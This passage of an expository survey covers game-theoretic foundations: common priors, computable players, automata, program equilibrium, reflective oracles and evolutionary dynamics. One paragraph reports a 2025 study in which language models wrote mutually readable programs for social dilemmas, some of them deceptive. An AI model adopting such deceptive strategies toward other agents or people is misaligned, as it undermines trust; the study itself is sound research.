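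Board's definition of rationality permits cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unless each player believes that her choice doesn't affect the other's. A suspect who thinks the other would copy whatever she did expects a payoff of 3 from staying silent and 1 from confessing. Her belief may be false, but it isn't illogical, so ruling it out requires a separate assumption about causes.

Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, starts from a similar argument, that rational and identical players should cooperate because they will act alike. Gilboa says that, whether or not one accepts this argument, it shows that the usual models of knowledge and decision may be inconsistent, and that people who build them should be careful not to assume that a player knows her own choice. Aumann makes this assumption when he keeps a player's action the same throughout each group of states.

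Bonanno suggests recording what a player believes before she chooses. Ann could then have the same 50–50 belief about Bob in two states but swerve in one and drive straight in the other. She would be rational only in the state where she swerves. An observer would still treat her action as part of the state, but she would have no beliefs about it, which is close to what Spohn and Levi wanted.

Frahm goes further, claiming that a common prior prevents players from changing their actions independently at all. Suppose that Ann picks the number 3 and Bob picks 2, and that each can infer the other's number from their own. If Ann considers picking 4 instead, she can't assume that Bob would still pick 2, because his picking 2 implies that she picks 3. Frahm concludes that when one player changes strategy the others must too, and that rational players will then cooperate.

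The argument works only if "when Bob picks 2, Ann picks 3" stays true while we suppose that Ann picks something else. Aumann can treat this statement as a description of what Ann actually does. The program in the five-and-ten problem made a similar mistake.

### Two players who both expect to win

Aumann calls the common prior the only element of his model that isn't a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach. Nothing in Savage's theory makes two people's probabilities agree. Aumann shows how much depends on agreement with a game in which the column player loses whatever the row player wins:

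| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee herself a payoff of 1 by playing top, and the column player can prevent her from getting more than 1 by playing left. The only correlated equilibrium is for them to play top and left.

Now suppose their priors differ. The row player gives probability 1/3 to each of the two cells worth 9 to her and 1/6 to each of the two cells worth −9. The column player swaps these probabilities. When the row player plays centre, she thinks middle is twice as likely as right, so she expects (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 9 = 3, compared with 2 from top. By the same calculation, the column player expects 3, compared with 2 from left. Both players are Bayes rational and expect to win 3, although the game is zero-sum.

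Vanderschraaf and Sillari's *Proof of Proposition 3.11* (2007) also covers players without a common prior. If they are rational, they still reach a correlated equilibrium, but a subjective one, in which each player's expectations use her own probabilities. This result rules out very little. An action is weakly dominated if some other action is never worse and sometimes better. Aumann notes that any two-player game without weakly dominated actions has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players consider every outcome possible. Kadane and Larkey were therefore largely right about what Savage's theory can establish by itself, since the theorem's power to rule out outcomes comes mostly from the common prior.

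### Where a common prior could come from

Aumann defends the assumption by contrasting probabilities with tastes. He points out that people ask experts for probabilities, but nobody can sensibly ask an expert what their own tastes should be. He thinks people with different information may reasonably assign different probabilities, but people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for doing so.

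*Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures* by Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992) gives this some support. It proves that players with different priors make the same choices, and expect the same payoffs, as players who share a prior but make certain mistakes in handling information. For example, someone may take a newspaper article at face value without considering how it would have read if the facts had been different. But people do read newspapers this way, so the result is also a reason to expect different priors in practice.

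The economist Faruk Gul argues in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted 2023) that the prior is problematic under either of two interpretations. If it describes a real earlier time, before Ann and Bob received their information, then Ann assigned a probability of two-thirds to her own swerving, and Savage's theory gives no reason why Bob's prior should match hers. If there was no such time, each state just lists what the players believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on. The prior is then a notational device, and it is unclear what it means to assume that the players share it.

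*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) describes Aumann's answer, also from 1998, that the earlier time can be hypothetical because axiomatic arguments often rely on situations that never existed. Aumann proved that players have a common prior if those with the same information always have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first condition already amounts to the common prior assumption. The economist Herbert Gintis attributes common priors to a common culture, which would make them a fact about particular societies rather than a requirement of rationality.

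Levi's view that a deliberating person has no probability for her own act also counts against the prior. Aumann could answer that Ann never uses the two-thirds, because she needs only her probabilities for Bob's action given her information, which are one-half or one. But these figures and Bob's matching ones fit only one distribution over the four cells of chicken, in which she swerves with probability two-thirds. Levi rejects probabilities for one's own acts even when they are only implied, as with the driver's windshield.

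Asking the players about finitely many levels of their beliefs would not settle whether they have a common prior. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) considers finite models in which the players' priors may differ but agree on which states are possible. For any such model and any number N, there is another finite model, with a common prior, in which the players have the same beliefs about the facts as in the first, the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to N levels.

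### Betting against all the players at once

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, derive correlated equilibrium without assuming priors. They want axioms about behaviour that an outsider can observe, as in the work of Savage and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. By de Finetti's standard, a person should not accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Nau and McCardle apply a similar standard to all the players together.

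In Aumann's zero-sum game, the method works like this. A row player who picks centre shows that she prefers its payoffs to those of top. She should therefore accept a side bet that gives her the payoff from centre in exchange for the payoff from top. She gains 9 − 2 = 7 on this bet if the column player picks middle and loses 9 + 2 = 11 if he picks right. An observer makes the same kind of bet with her for bottom against top, and with the column player for middle and right against left. Each bet counts only if the player picks the action in question. The players' combined winnings from the bets are:

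| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Centre | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| Bottom | −3 | −4 | −4 |

The observer can't lose, and she makes money unless the players choose top and left. With the different priors described earlier, each player expects to gain 1 from the bets, but together they lose 4.

Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if no combination of such bets wins the observer money at that outcome without risking a loss at another. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. By a standard result about linear inequalities, either the observer has a winning combination of bets, or some probability distribution gives the outcome positive probability and leaves no player expecting to lose on any of the bets. The requirement that no player expects to lose gives the inequalities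 that define a correlated equilibrium. The players then act as if they had a common prior, which Nau and McCardle count as a theorem instead of an assumption.

The standard is a weak test of a single outcome. In chicken every outcome passes, even the crash, because the Nash equilibrium in which both players randomise gives it a probability of one-ninth. The standard also requires more of individuals than avoiding their own sure losses. Nau and McCardle acknowledge that if each player does only that, and all of them know this about each other, their priors can still differ. The row player who expects to gain 1 has no reason of her own to refuse the bet just because the column player is making a matching mistake. Requiring the group to avoid sure losses therefore replaces Aumann's common prior. The advantage is that an outsider can apply this requirement to the payoffs and actions without asking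 what anyone believed before the game. The observer takes part by placing bets, but the states describe only the players' actions, not hers.

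## Can a perfectly rational player be a computer program?

Aumann's states include Ann's action, but not the reasoning that leads her to it. The economist Ken Binmore objected that if the state already settles what every player does, the model leaves no room for conscious choice. He wanted to model how players think, and concluded that a theorist who takes conscious choice seriously has to describe the players as computing machines. The second part of *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore 1988) explores what this involves.

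Dekel, in *Discussion of "Foundations of game theory"*, replies that the standard approach can allow for choice more simply, by giving each player her own set of states that describe everything except what she does, much as Spohn and Levi recommend. Dekel also doubts that machines are a better starting point than assumptions from psychology, since both rest on intuition about how people decide. Separate sets of states would let Ann choose freely, but the model would again leave out Ann and her reasoning.

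### A program that nobody can match

The usual model of a computing machine is the Turing machine, which has unlimited memory and follows a finite list of instructions one step at a time. Binmore (1987), in the first part of *Modeling Rational Players*, imagined two such machines exchanging complete descriptions of themselves before they play. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponent by working through the opponent's instructions. Binmore argued that it can't both predict its opponent perfectly and take part in the game.

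In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the sides are the same, and the evader wins it if they differ. Suppose M is a perfect matcher, meaning that when given the code of any evader, M finishes its calculation and shows the side that the evader shows against it.

1. Write an evader, D, that takes M's code and its own code, runs M on D, and shows the opposite of the result. (D can refer to its own code, because a standard theorem about computation lets a program reproduce its own text.)
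2. M always finishes, so it finishes when it plays against D. Suppose it shows heads.
3. D's simulation of M then finishes as well, also with heads, and D shows tails.
4. If M shows tails instead, D shows heads. Either way M fails to match D, so M is not a perfect matcher.

The argument works for any M, so no program is a perfect matcher. Extra computing power doesn't help if both players have it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers players with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with this device can predict an ordinary program but can't, in general, predict another player who has one.

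The proof requires M to finish. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, points out that the rules of a game don't cover a player who never makes a move, and adds a default action for this case. Suppose that both pennies start heads up and that a program that never finishes leaves its penny as it is. A matcher can then win every time by simulating its opponent and copying the result. If it plays D, the two programs simulate each other forever, so both pennies stay on heads and the matcher wins. But no evader can then be perfect, because the copying matcher beats every evader, whether or not the evader finishes.

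Rubinstein shows more generally that if the default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that gives a best reply to every opposing program. Matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomising, so at least one player has no such program. Many of these ideas appeared earlier in Binmore's article and in Luca Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990). Church's thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure we would intuitively call a calculation. If that is right, the impossibility applies to every player who decides by following rules.

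Rubinstein doubts that this is the most important limit on rationality, because players run short of time and memory long before they meet a problem that no program can solve. The proof also rules out only a program that does well against every opponent, so there may still be one that does well against most.

### Strategies with no computable best reply

In some repeated games, no program can play optimally against a certain opponent, even when that opponent's strategy is known. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) proved that in many repeated games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategy that a Turing machine can play has no best reply that a Turing machine can play. The economist Vicki Knoblauch had published a similar result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1994.

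An invented quiz shows how this can happen. The quizmaster numbers all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. On day k, the contestant must answer the question "If program k ever stops, will it print 0 or 1?" She receives $1 a day. Every night the quizmaster runs each program asked about so far for a few more steps. If a program stops and its output differs from her answer, the payments end for good. The quizmaster does only a finite amount of work each night, so a computer program could run the quiz.

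The best reply is never to give an answer that could turn out wrong, and no program can do this. Take any program P that answers every day. The list includes a program that finds its own number k, works out what P will answer on day k, and prints the opposite. That program stops, so P's answer on day k is wrong and P's payments will eventually end. Storing the right answer for day k would improve P, but the new version would make a mistake on some other day.

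How much this matters depends on how much the contestant cares about the distant future. A program that stores the first thousand correct answers makes no mistake before day 1,001. If the contestant values later dollars less, as Nachbar and Zame's players do, she can get as close to the best possible result as she likes by using a program that stores more answers, but no program achieves it exactly.

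Prediction can also fail for players with unlimited computing power. The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed this in 2001 with a repeated game of matching pennies in which the prizes differ from a dollar by small random amounts. They assumed that each player knows her own prizes but not the other's, and always acts optimally on her predictions. Such a player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, which almost never happens with random prizes. In almost every round she therefore shows one side for certain. An opponent who could foresee her choice would exploit it, which would change what she wants to do. Foster and Young concluded that at least one player keeps making bad predictions, whatever the players believed at the start and however they learn.

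### Machines that can't count

Other economists modeled the players as much weaker machines called finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. These states are conditions of the machine, not states of the world in Savage's sense. Each internal state prescribes a move and, together with the opponent's move, determines the next internal state. For example, the strategy "stay silent until the other player confesses, then always confess" needs two internal states, one for each move.

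Abraham Neyman used such machines in 1985 to explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. Both players should confess in round 100, because neither can be punished afterward. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they should confess in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to round 1. Yet people often cooperate for most of such a game.

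Suppose that each player chooses an automaton with at most 50 internal states, and that both choose the two-state machine above. Both players then stay silent and get 3 in every round. A player would like to confess only in round 100, but her machine can't count that far. With at most 50 states, it must have returned to an earlier state by round 51, and it then repeats its earlier moves as long as the opponent stays silent, so if it hasn't confessed by round 50, it never will. If it first confesses in round 50, she gets 5 in that round and at most 1 in each of the remaining 50, a total of at most 55. Staying silent for those 51 rounds would give her 153. So each player's machine is a best reply to the other's.

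In a version that Rubinstein bases on Neyman's paper, the machines also have to send each other messages, which takes up internal states they could otherwise use for counting. Rubinstein doubts that this explains how people behave, because even players with plenty of time and talent would probably not confess at once in a game that isn't long. He suspects that people don't reason backwards from the last round, although mathematicians do so routinely.

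In a model that Rubinstein published in 1986, machines can be of any size, but players prefer fewer internal states. They care first about their payoffs in an endlessly repeated game and use the number of states only to break ties. Even this slight preference makes the two-state machines unstable. While both players stay silent, neither machine uses the state that punishes confession, so a player can remove that state without lowering their payoff. The other player's best reply is then to confess in every round, and cooperation collapses.

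Cooperation can survive if the machines use their punishments from time to time. Consider a three-state machine that confesses twice, stays silent until the other player confesses, and then starts again. Two copies of this machine each earn 1 in the first two rounds and 3 in every later round. Once both are silent, a player who confesses gets 5, 1, 1 over the next three rounds instead of 3, 3, 3, which is worse unless she is very impatient. She also can't drop a state, because she needs all three to confess twice and then stay silent. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein showed in 1988 that whenever two machines are in equilibrium in such a model, they have the same number of states.

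Somebody outside the game still has to choose the automaton that plays it, and may need to be more capable than the automaton. Nachbar and Zame note that every strategy an automaton can play has a best reply that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find it, but Turing machines can themselves play strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best reply.

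### Paying for computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends Rubinstein's approach to Turing machines. In its first example, a single player sees a large odd number and can guess whether it is prime. A correct guess pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to guess pays $1. In standard game theory she should always work out the answer, because computing time does not reduce her payoff. In practice, once the number is long enough, the computing time is worth more to her than the extra dollar she could win, and she should decline.

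In their model, each player chooses a machine, and her utility depends on everyone's actions and on the complexity of the machines. Complexity can mean running time, memory or program length, and it can vary with the input. This allows a simpler explanation of cooperation in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma. A player who confesses only in the last round gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, so if keeping count of the rounds lowers her utility by more than 2, she is better off not counting.

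However, a game may have no equilibrium if computation reduces a player's payoff. In Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Using a machine that always plays the same move reduces the player's payoff by 1, and using a machine that randomises reduces it by 2.

- Suppose that player 1's machine randomises. She could instead always play the move that beats player 2's most likely move. Her expected payoff from the game would be at least as high as before, and she would save 1. So neither player randomises in equilibrium.
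- Suppose that both machines always play the same move. Then at least one player isn't winning, and she could win by switching to the move that beats her opponent's.

So no pair of machines is in equilibrium. Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium relies on randomisation being free, and Halpern and Pass show that, under natural conditions, equilibria exist again if it is. A limit on free computation can also remove the equilibrium. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps are free and the machines have only fair coins. Any fixed number of tosses gives probabilities such as 1/4 or 3/8, never exactly 1/3, so a machine can't compute the required strategy within the free steps.

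Halpern and Pass state two idealisations. The players know how much running each machine would reduce their utility, and working out which machine is best does not reduce it. The second assumption puts part of the decision maker back outside the model, since the model leaves out the effort she spends deciding how much her machine should compute. Including that effort would raise the same question about how she chooses the amount of effort. Halpern and Pass defend the assumption for players experienced enough to know how the machines behave. Their *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2019) also starts with players who choose a Turing machine to play for them.

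### Programs that read each other

D defeats M in the proof with the pennies by using its access to M's code, but in the prisoner's dilemma, access to the other program's code can make cooperation possible. Suppose each suspect submits a program, and each program can read the other before it moves. Both suspects submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent. Otherwise, confess." Both programs stay silent, and each suspect gets 3. If one suspect submits anything else, the other's program confesses and the first suspect gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing programs.

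The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of solution a program equilibrium in 2004, and the idea is older. Rubinstein describes it in 1998, following work from the 1980s. In Rubinstein's version a program receives only its opponent's text, so it needs a way to recognise itself. It has four commands:

1. Write down a stored copy of commands 2 to 4.
2. Check that the other program has four commands and that its last three match this copy.
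3. Check that its first command is to write down the same copy.
4. If both checks succeed, stay silent. Otherwise, confess.

The text of commands 2 to 4 appears twice in the program, once as instructions and once as material to copy, so the program doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself.

Confessing is still the better move against any fixed move by the other suspect. But the suspects now choose programs, and the other program's move depends on which program it meets. Rubinstein notes that in other games too, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the other player tried to punish her. In chicken, Bob can hold Ann to 2 by driving straight, and she can do the same to him. Two programs can therefore sustain the outcome where both drivers always swerve and get 6 each, more than the 5.25 they could get from Aumann's referee. But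 they can also sustain the outcomes where one driver gets 7 and the other 2.

Comparing texts is fragile, because a single extra space makes two programs different. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will stay silent against it, and stays silent if it finds one. When two such programs meet, even if they are worded differently, a proof that both stay silent would lead each to find it and stay silent. By Löb's theorem, this is enough for such a proof to exist, so both stay silent. The program in the five-and-ten problem takes the smaller note because of the same theorem.

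Language models have made this setting easier to study in experiments because they can write the programs themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs that could read each other in repeated social dilemmas. They tested how well the models could predict and classify such programs, and followed how the programs changed from round to round. Some of the strategies were cooperative, some simply maximised payoffs, and some were deceptive. Being able to read an opponent's code therefore doesn't ensure cooperation, although the approximate program equilibria they studied include outcomes that are ruled out in ordinary games.

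Program equilibrium assumes that every player sees the code that will actually run. If a suspect could show one program and run another, the other suspect would have no reason to trust what she read. Somebody also has to collect the programs, run them and carry out the moves. The suspects choose programs just as the traveller chose between the bus and walking, so the separation of decision maker and world now applies to the people who write the programs instead of the players in the game.

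### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues remove the special status of players more thoroughly. In their model, a player is part of the program that describes the world, like any other object. To decide, a player needs to compare what would happen after each of its actions. The outcomes may depend on other players, who have to predict this player in order to make their own comparisons. If the players simulated each other, the simulations would never end, so they consult a "reflective oracle" instead.

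The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program X returns 1 greater than p?", where X may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This exception lets the oracle answer correctly about programs like D. Suppose that a program asks whether it is more likely than not to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one-half, so the rules allow the random answer.

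In matching pennies, let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads and q the probability that the evader does. Each player shows heads if the oracle answers that heads is better. Heads is better for the matcher if q is above one-half, and for the evader if p is below one-half.

- If q were above one-half, the matcher would always show heads, so p would be 1. The evader would then always show tails, so q would be 0, which is a contradiction.
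- If q were below one-half, the matcher would always show tails, so p would be 0. The evader would then always show heads, so q would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
- So q is one-half. The evader randomises only if neither side is better for it, so p is one-half too.

This is the Nash equilibrium of the game, but the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from either player deciding to randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

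The second half of this result also shows that the oracle the players share determines which equilibrium they reach. With one reflective oracle, Ann swerves and Bob drives straight, and with another, they do the reverse, although their reasoning is the same in both cases. Aumann's assumption of a common prior similarly coordinates the players' expectations before anyone chooses.

### Learning what the other players are like

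Ann and Bob could instead start with uncertain beliefs about each other and learn as they play. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that in an infinitely repeated game such learning leads to approximately a Nash equilibrium, provided that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to satisfy, because each player's strategy is a best reply to her own beliefs, and the others must give that best reply positive probability.

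*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players consider only strategies of the form "stay silent until round t, or until the other confesses, and then always confess", where t may be infinite. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also on the list, so both players meet the grain of truth condition. If the list also includes tit for tat, which begins with silence and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be a strategy that isn't on the list, and then the condition fails. A player who reasons about a set of strategies usually has to be more powerful than any strategy in it.

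Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a list of all programs that can consult a reflective oracle. A player gives each program some probability, updates these probabilities as the game goes on, and chooses the best reply. A program with the oracle can do all of this, so the player's own strategy is on the list the other players consider. This is consistent with Nachbar and Zame's theorem because the best replies come from programs with an oracle, and an ordinary computer may be unable to play them.

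An ordinary program can't replace a reflective oracle either, but it can approximate one. Leike and colleagues construct a program that keeps revising its answers and eventually settles on those of a reflective oracle. Nobody can tell when it has settled, so a player with a deadline may act on an answer that will later change.

The players also need to know which game they are playing. In another example from Leike and colleagues, two players of matching pennies don't know the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. The second could easily do better, but it starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine will leave it with nothing forever. It never tests this belief, so it never learns that the belief is false. A remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according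 to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes the player explore, and players who use Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game.

Later work applies the same tools to a player's beliefs about itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* bases a general theory on such beliefs. Its agents assign probabilities to whole "universes", each of which includes the agent, and predict their own actions along with everything else. Spohn and Levi would deny that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own actions.

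These agents consider simpler universes more probable. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both. An agent therefore expects, to some degree, that others will act as it does. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it treats its own silence as evidence that the copy will stay silent, so it cooperates. Unlike the programs in a program equilibrium, it doesn't need to read the copy's code. But it must reason evidentially, which causal decision theorists reject. The most general version of the theory also relies on a reflective oracle, so an actual computer could at best approximate it.

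## What is left of game theory when no player deliberates?

Players who predict one another by reasoning soon need abilities that no ordinary computer has. John Nash had already described a way to do without this reasoning in his 1950 Princeton thesis, which introduced his equilibrium. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when Nash received the Nobel prize, quotes the thesis's two interpretations of the equilibrium.

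Nash equilibrium has two interpretations. In one, rational players who know the whole game play it once. A theory that tells each of them what to do has to recommend a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise a player who knew the recommendation would depart from it. In the other, which Nash called "mass action", each position in the game has a large population, and one person is drawn at random from each population every time the game is played. These people don't have to know the structure of the game or reason about it. They learn from experience how well each action does, and then use only the actions with the highest payoff against the current mix. If the frequencies of the actions are stable, they therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

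Nobody has to randomise in this version. If a third of the people always play rock, a third always play paper and a third always play scissors, a newcomer who meets one of them at random faces the same odds as against a single player who chooses each move with probability one third.

Nash never published the mass-action interpretation, and it remained largely unknown for decades. Binmore later distinguished the same two ways to reach an equilibrium. He called the process eductive if players reason their way there and evolutive if they arrive by trial and selection.

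### Why snakes wrestle

Biologists found the evolutive route without knowing about Nash's thesis. Male snakes of many species wrestle over mates without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack an opponent that turns away. The accepted explanation was that this restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether it could also benefit the individual animal.

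They simulated contests between five inherited strategies:

- Hawk always fights dangerously.
- Mouse only displays, and runs away if attacked.
- Bully attacks, but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting.
- Retaliator displays, but answers an attack with an attack.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, but occasionally tries an attack of its own.

An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, and each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of causing one. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the 15 pairings. A Hawk averaged −19.5 points against Hawks and a Mouse averaged 19.5, so Mice would spread in a population of Hawks. A Retaliator averaged 29 against Retaliators, and no other strategy did better against them.

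Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once most of a population has adopted it, no mutant strategy would reproduce faster. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff of strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J,

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant meets almost only I-players, so usually only the first line matters. If the mutant does exactly as well against I-players as they do against each other, it can become common by chance, and then its results against its own kind matter too. Either way, I is a best reply to itself, so two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium. The converse fails because a Nash equilibrium doesn't have to meet the condition on ties.

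Maynard Smith and Price counted Retaliator as evolutionarily stable, but it narrowly fails their own exact definition. Mice and Retaliators never attack each other, so both average a payoff of 29 against either type, and the number of Mice can drift upwards. Once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators, because they take advantage of Mice.

In another model, no animal can be injured, and the one prepared to wait longer wins a prize worth v. No fixed waiting time is stable, since a mutant that waits slightly longer wins every contest. If the others wait so long that the cost exceeds v, a mutant that gives up at once does better. In the stable population, waiting costs x have density (1/v)e^(−x/v), and every waiting time has an average net payoff of zero. Each animal may have its own fixed waiting time or vary it from contest to contest.

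### Hawks and doves

The best-known model of animal conflict has only two strategies. Two doves share the prize, a dove gives way to a hawk, and two hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other is injured. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and an injury costs 6. Each of two fighting hawks then expects (2 − 6)/2 = −2. The table gives the payoff to the animal that uses the row strategy:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
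|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share x of the population are hawks, a hawk expects −2x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 4x and a dove expects 1 − x. The difference is 1 − 3x, so hawks do better than doves when they make up less than a third of the population and worse when they make up more. At one-third, both get 2/3. Every strategy does equally well against this mix, so by the condition on ties, the mix is evolutionarily stable if it does better against any mutant group than the group does against itself. For a group with a share q of hawks, the difference is (1/3 − q)(1 − 3q) = 3(1/3 − q)², which is positive for any q other than one-third.

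This shows that a small disturbance would be at a disadvantage, but not how the population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied an equation for that. They assumed that offspring inherit their parent's strategy, and that the number of animals using strategy i grows at a rate equal to its payoff fᵢ. Its share xᵢ of the population then grows at the rate by which fᵢ exceeds the average payoff f̄:

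dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is now known as the replicator equation. For the share of hawks it becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x).

When 60 per cent of the population are hawks, their share falls at a rate of 0.192 per unit of time, and when 10 per cent are hawks, it rises at a rate of 0.063. Close to one-third, the gap between the share and one-third shrinks at a proportional rate of 2/3, so it halves about once per unit of time. The population returns to one-third hawks from any starting mix that contains both strategies, although each animal gets 2/3 on average there and would get 1 if all were doves.

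### Rest points that are not equilibria

A population of only doves also stays as it is, because the equation multiplies the hawks' advantage by their share of the population, which is zero. A single hawk would do better than the doves, so this rest point isn't a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of a population in which everyone stays silent in the prisoner's dilemma.

The economist Jörgen Weibull, one of the speakers recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, listed the links that do hold. They apply to the replicator equation and to a wide class of processes in which people imitate strategies already in use:

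- A rest point at which every strategy is present is a Nash equilibrium.
- A rest point that is stable against small disturbances is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and its mix converges, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

If people also try strategies that nobody is using whenever these would do better than average, every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Weibull remarked that this goes somewhat beyond the spirit of mass action, because people have to do some calculation to find a good strategy they have never seen.

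None of these results guarantees that a population reaches a Nash equilibrium or stays near one. But Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from degenerate cases, an evolutionarily stable mix is also stable under their equation. The converse holds with two strategies but fails with three. In their counterexample, a small group with its own mix of strategies 1 and 2 does better on average than the rest of the population, so the existing mix isn't evolutionarily stable. But within the group, users of strategy 2 do much better than users of strategy 1, so the group's mix changes as it grows, and the population spirals back to the existing mix. The group could keep its advantage only if its more successful members shared their gains with the others.

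### Populations that go round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a population can fail to converge. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock's payoff is s − p, paper's is r − s and scissors' is p − r. The average payoff is zero, because every win is somebody else's loss, so each share's growth rate equals its payoff. These three rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. A population that starts away from equal shares can't reach them, because the product is largest there. Instead it cycles. When rock is common, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again.

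Each strategy's average share over a cycle still equals its share in the Nash equilibrium. Rock's share returns to its starting value at the end of the cycle, so its growth rate, s − p, must average zero. Scissors and paper therefore have the same average share. By the same argument, all three shares average one-third.

Small changes to the game can make the cycles grow or shrink. If a loss lowers a player's payoff by 2 instead of 1, the product falls and the population spirals outwards, away from the only Nash equilibrium. If a tie slightly lowers both players' payoffs, the mix with equal shares is evolutionarily stable and the population spirals inwards. But the inward spiral is guaranteed only if animals reproduce continuously. Taylor and Jonker found that if each generation replaces the last in one step, the population overshoots, and if the penalty for ties is small enough, it moves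 outwards again.

Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described a natural example in *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996). Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and take over large territories, blue males guard their mates, and yellow males look like females and sneak into other males' territories. Orange does well against blue, blue against yellow, and yellow against orange. Sinervo and Lively estimated each type's mating success from field data and found that each could invade one other type when rare and be invaded by the third when common. Their model predicted cycles, and the proportions oscillated over the six years of the study. That was only about one full cycle, so the measured advantages of each type are better evidence for the mechanism than the counts alone.

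*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2014), by Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins, reports an experiment with human players. Each participant played continuously against a whole group of eight, while an on-screen coloured map showed what every possible choice would currently earn. When participants could change their strategy only gradually, the group's mix of strategies clearly cycled in the direction that standard learning models predict. When they could change it instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control sessions with separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent. The group's average mix over time was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium. The participants were presumably thinking about what to do, so the experiment suggests that a model without deliberation can describe the behaviour of people who deliberate.

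### Is there a rule that always finds the equilibrium?

The cycles may be due to what the players know, rather than to crude rules such as imitation. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule of adjustment uncoupled if each player's change of strategy can depend on what everyone is doing and on her own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. The replicator equation is uncoupled, and so is moving towards a best reply. They prove that no uncoupled rule is certain to lead to a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one. The theorem covers smooth rules without randomness, and it requires small deviations from the equilibrium to die out exponentially.

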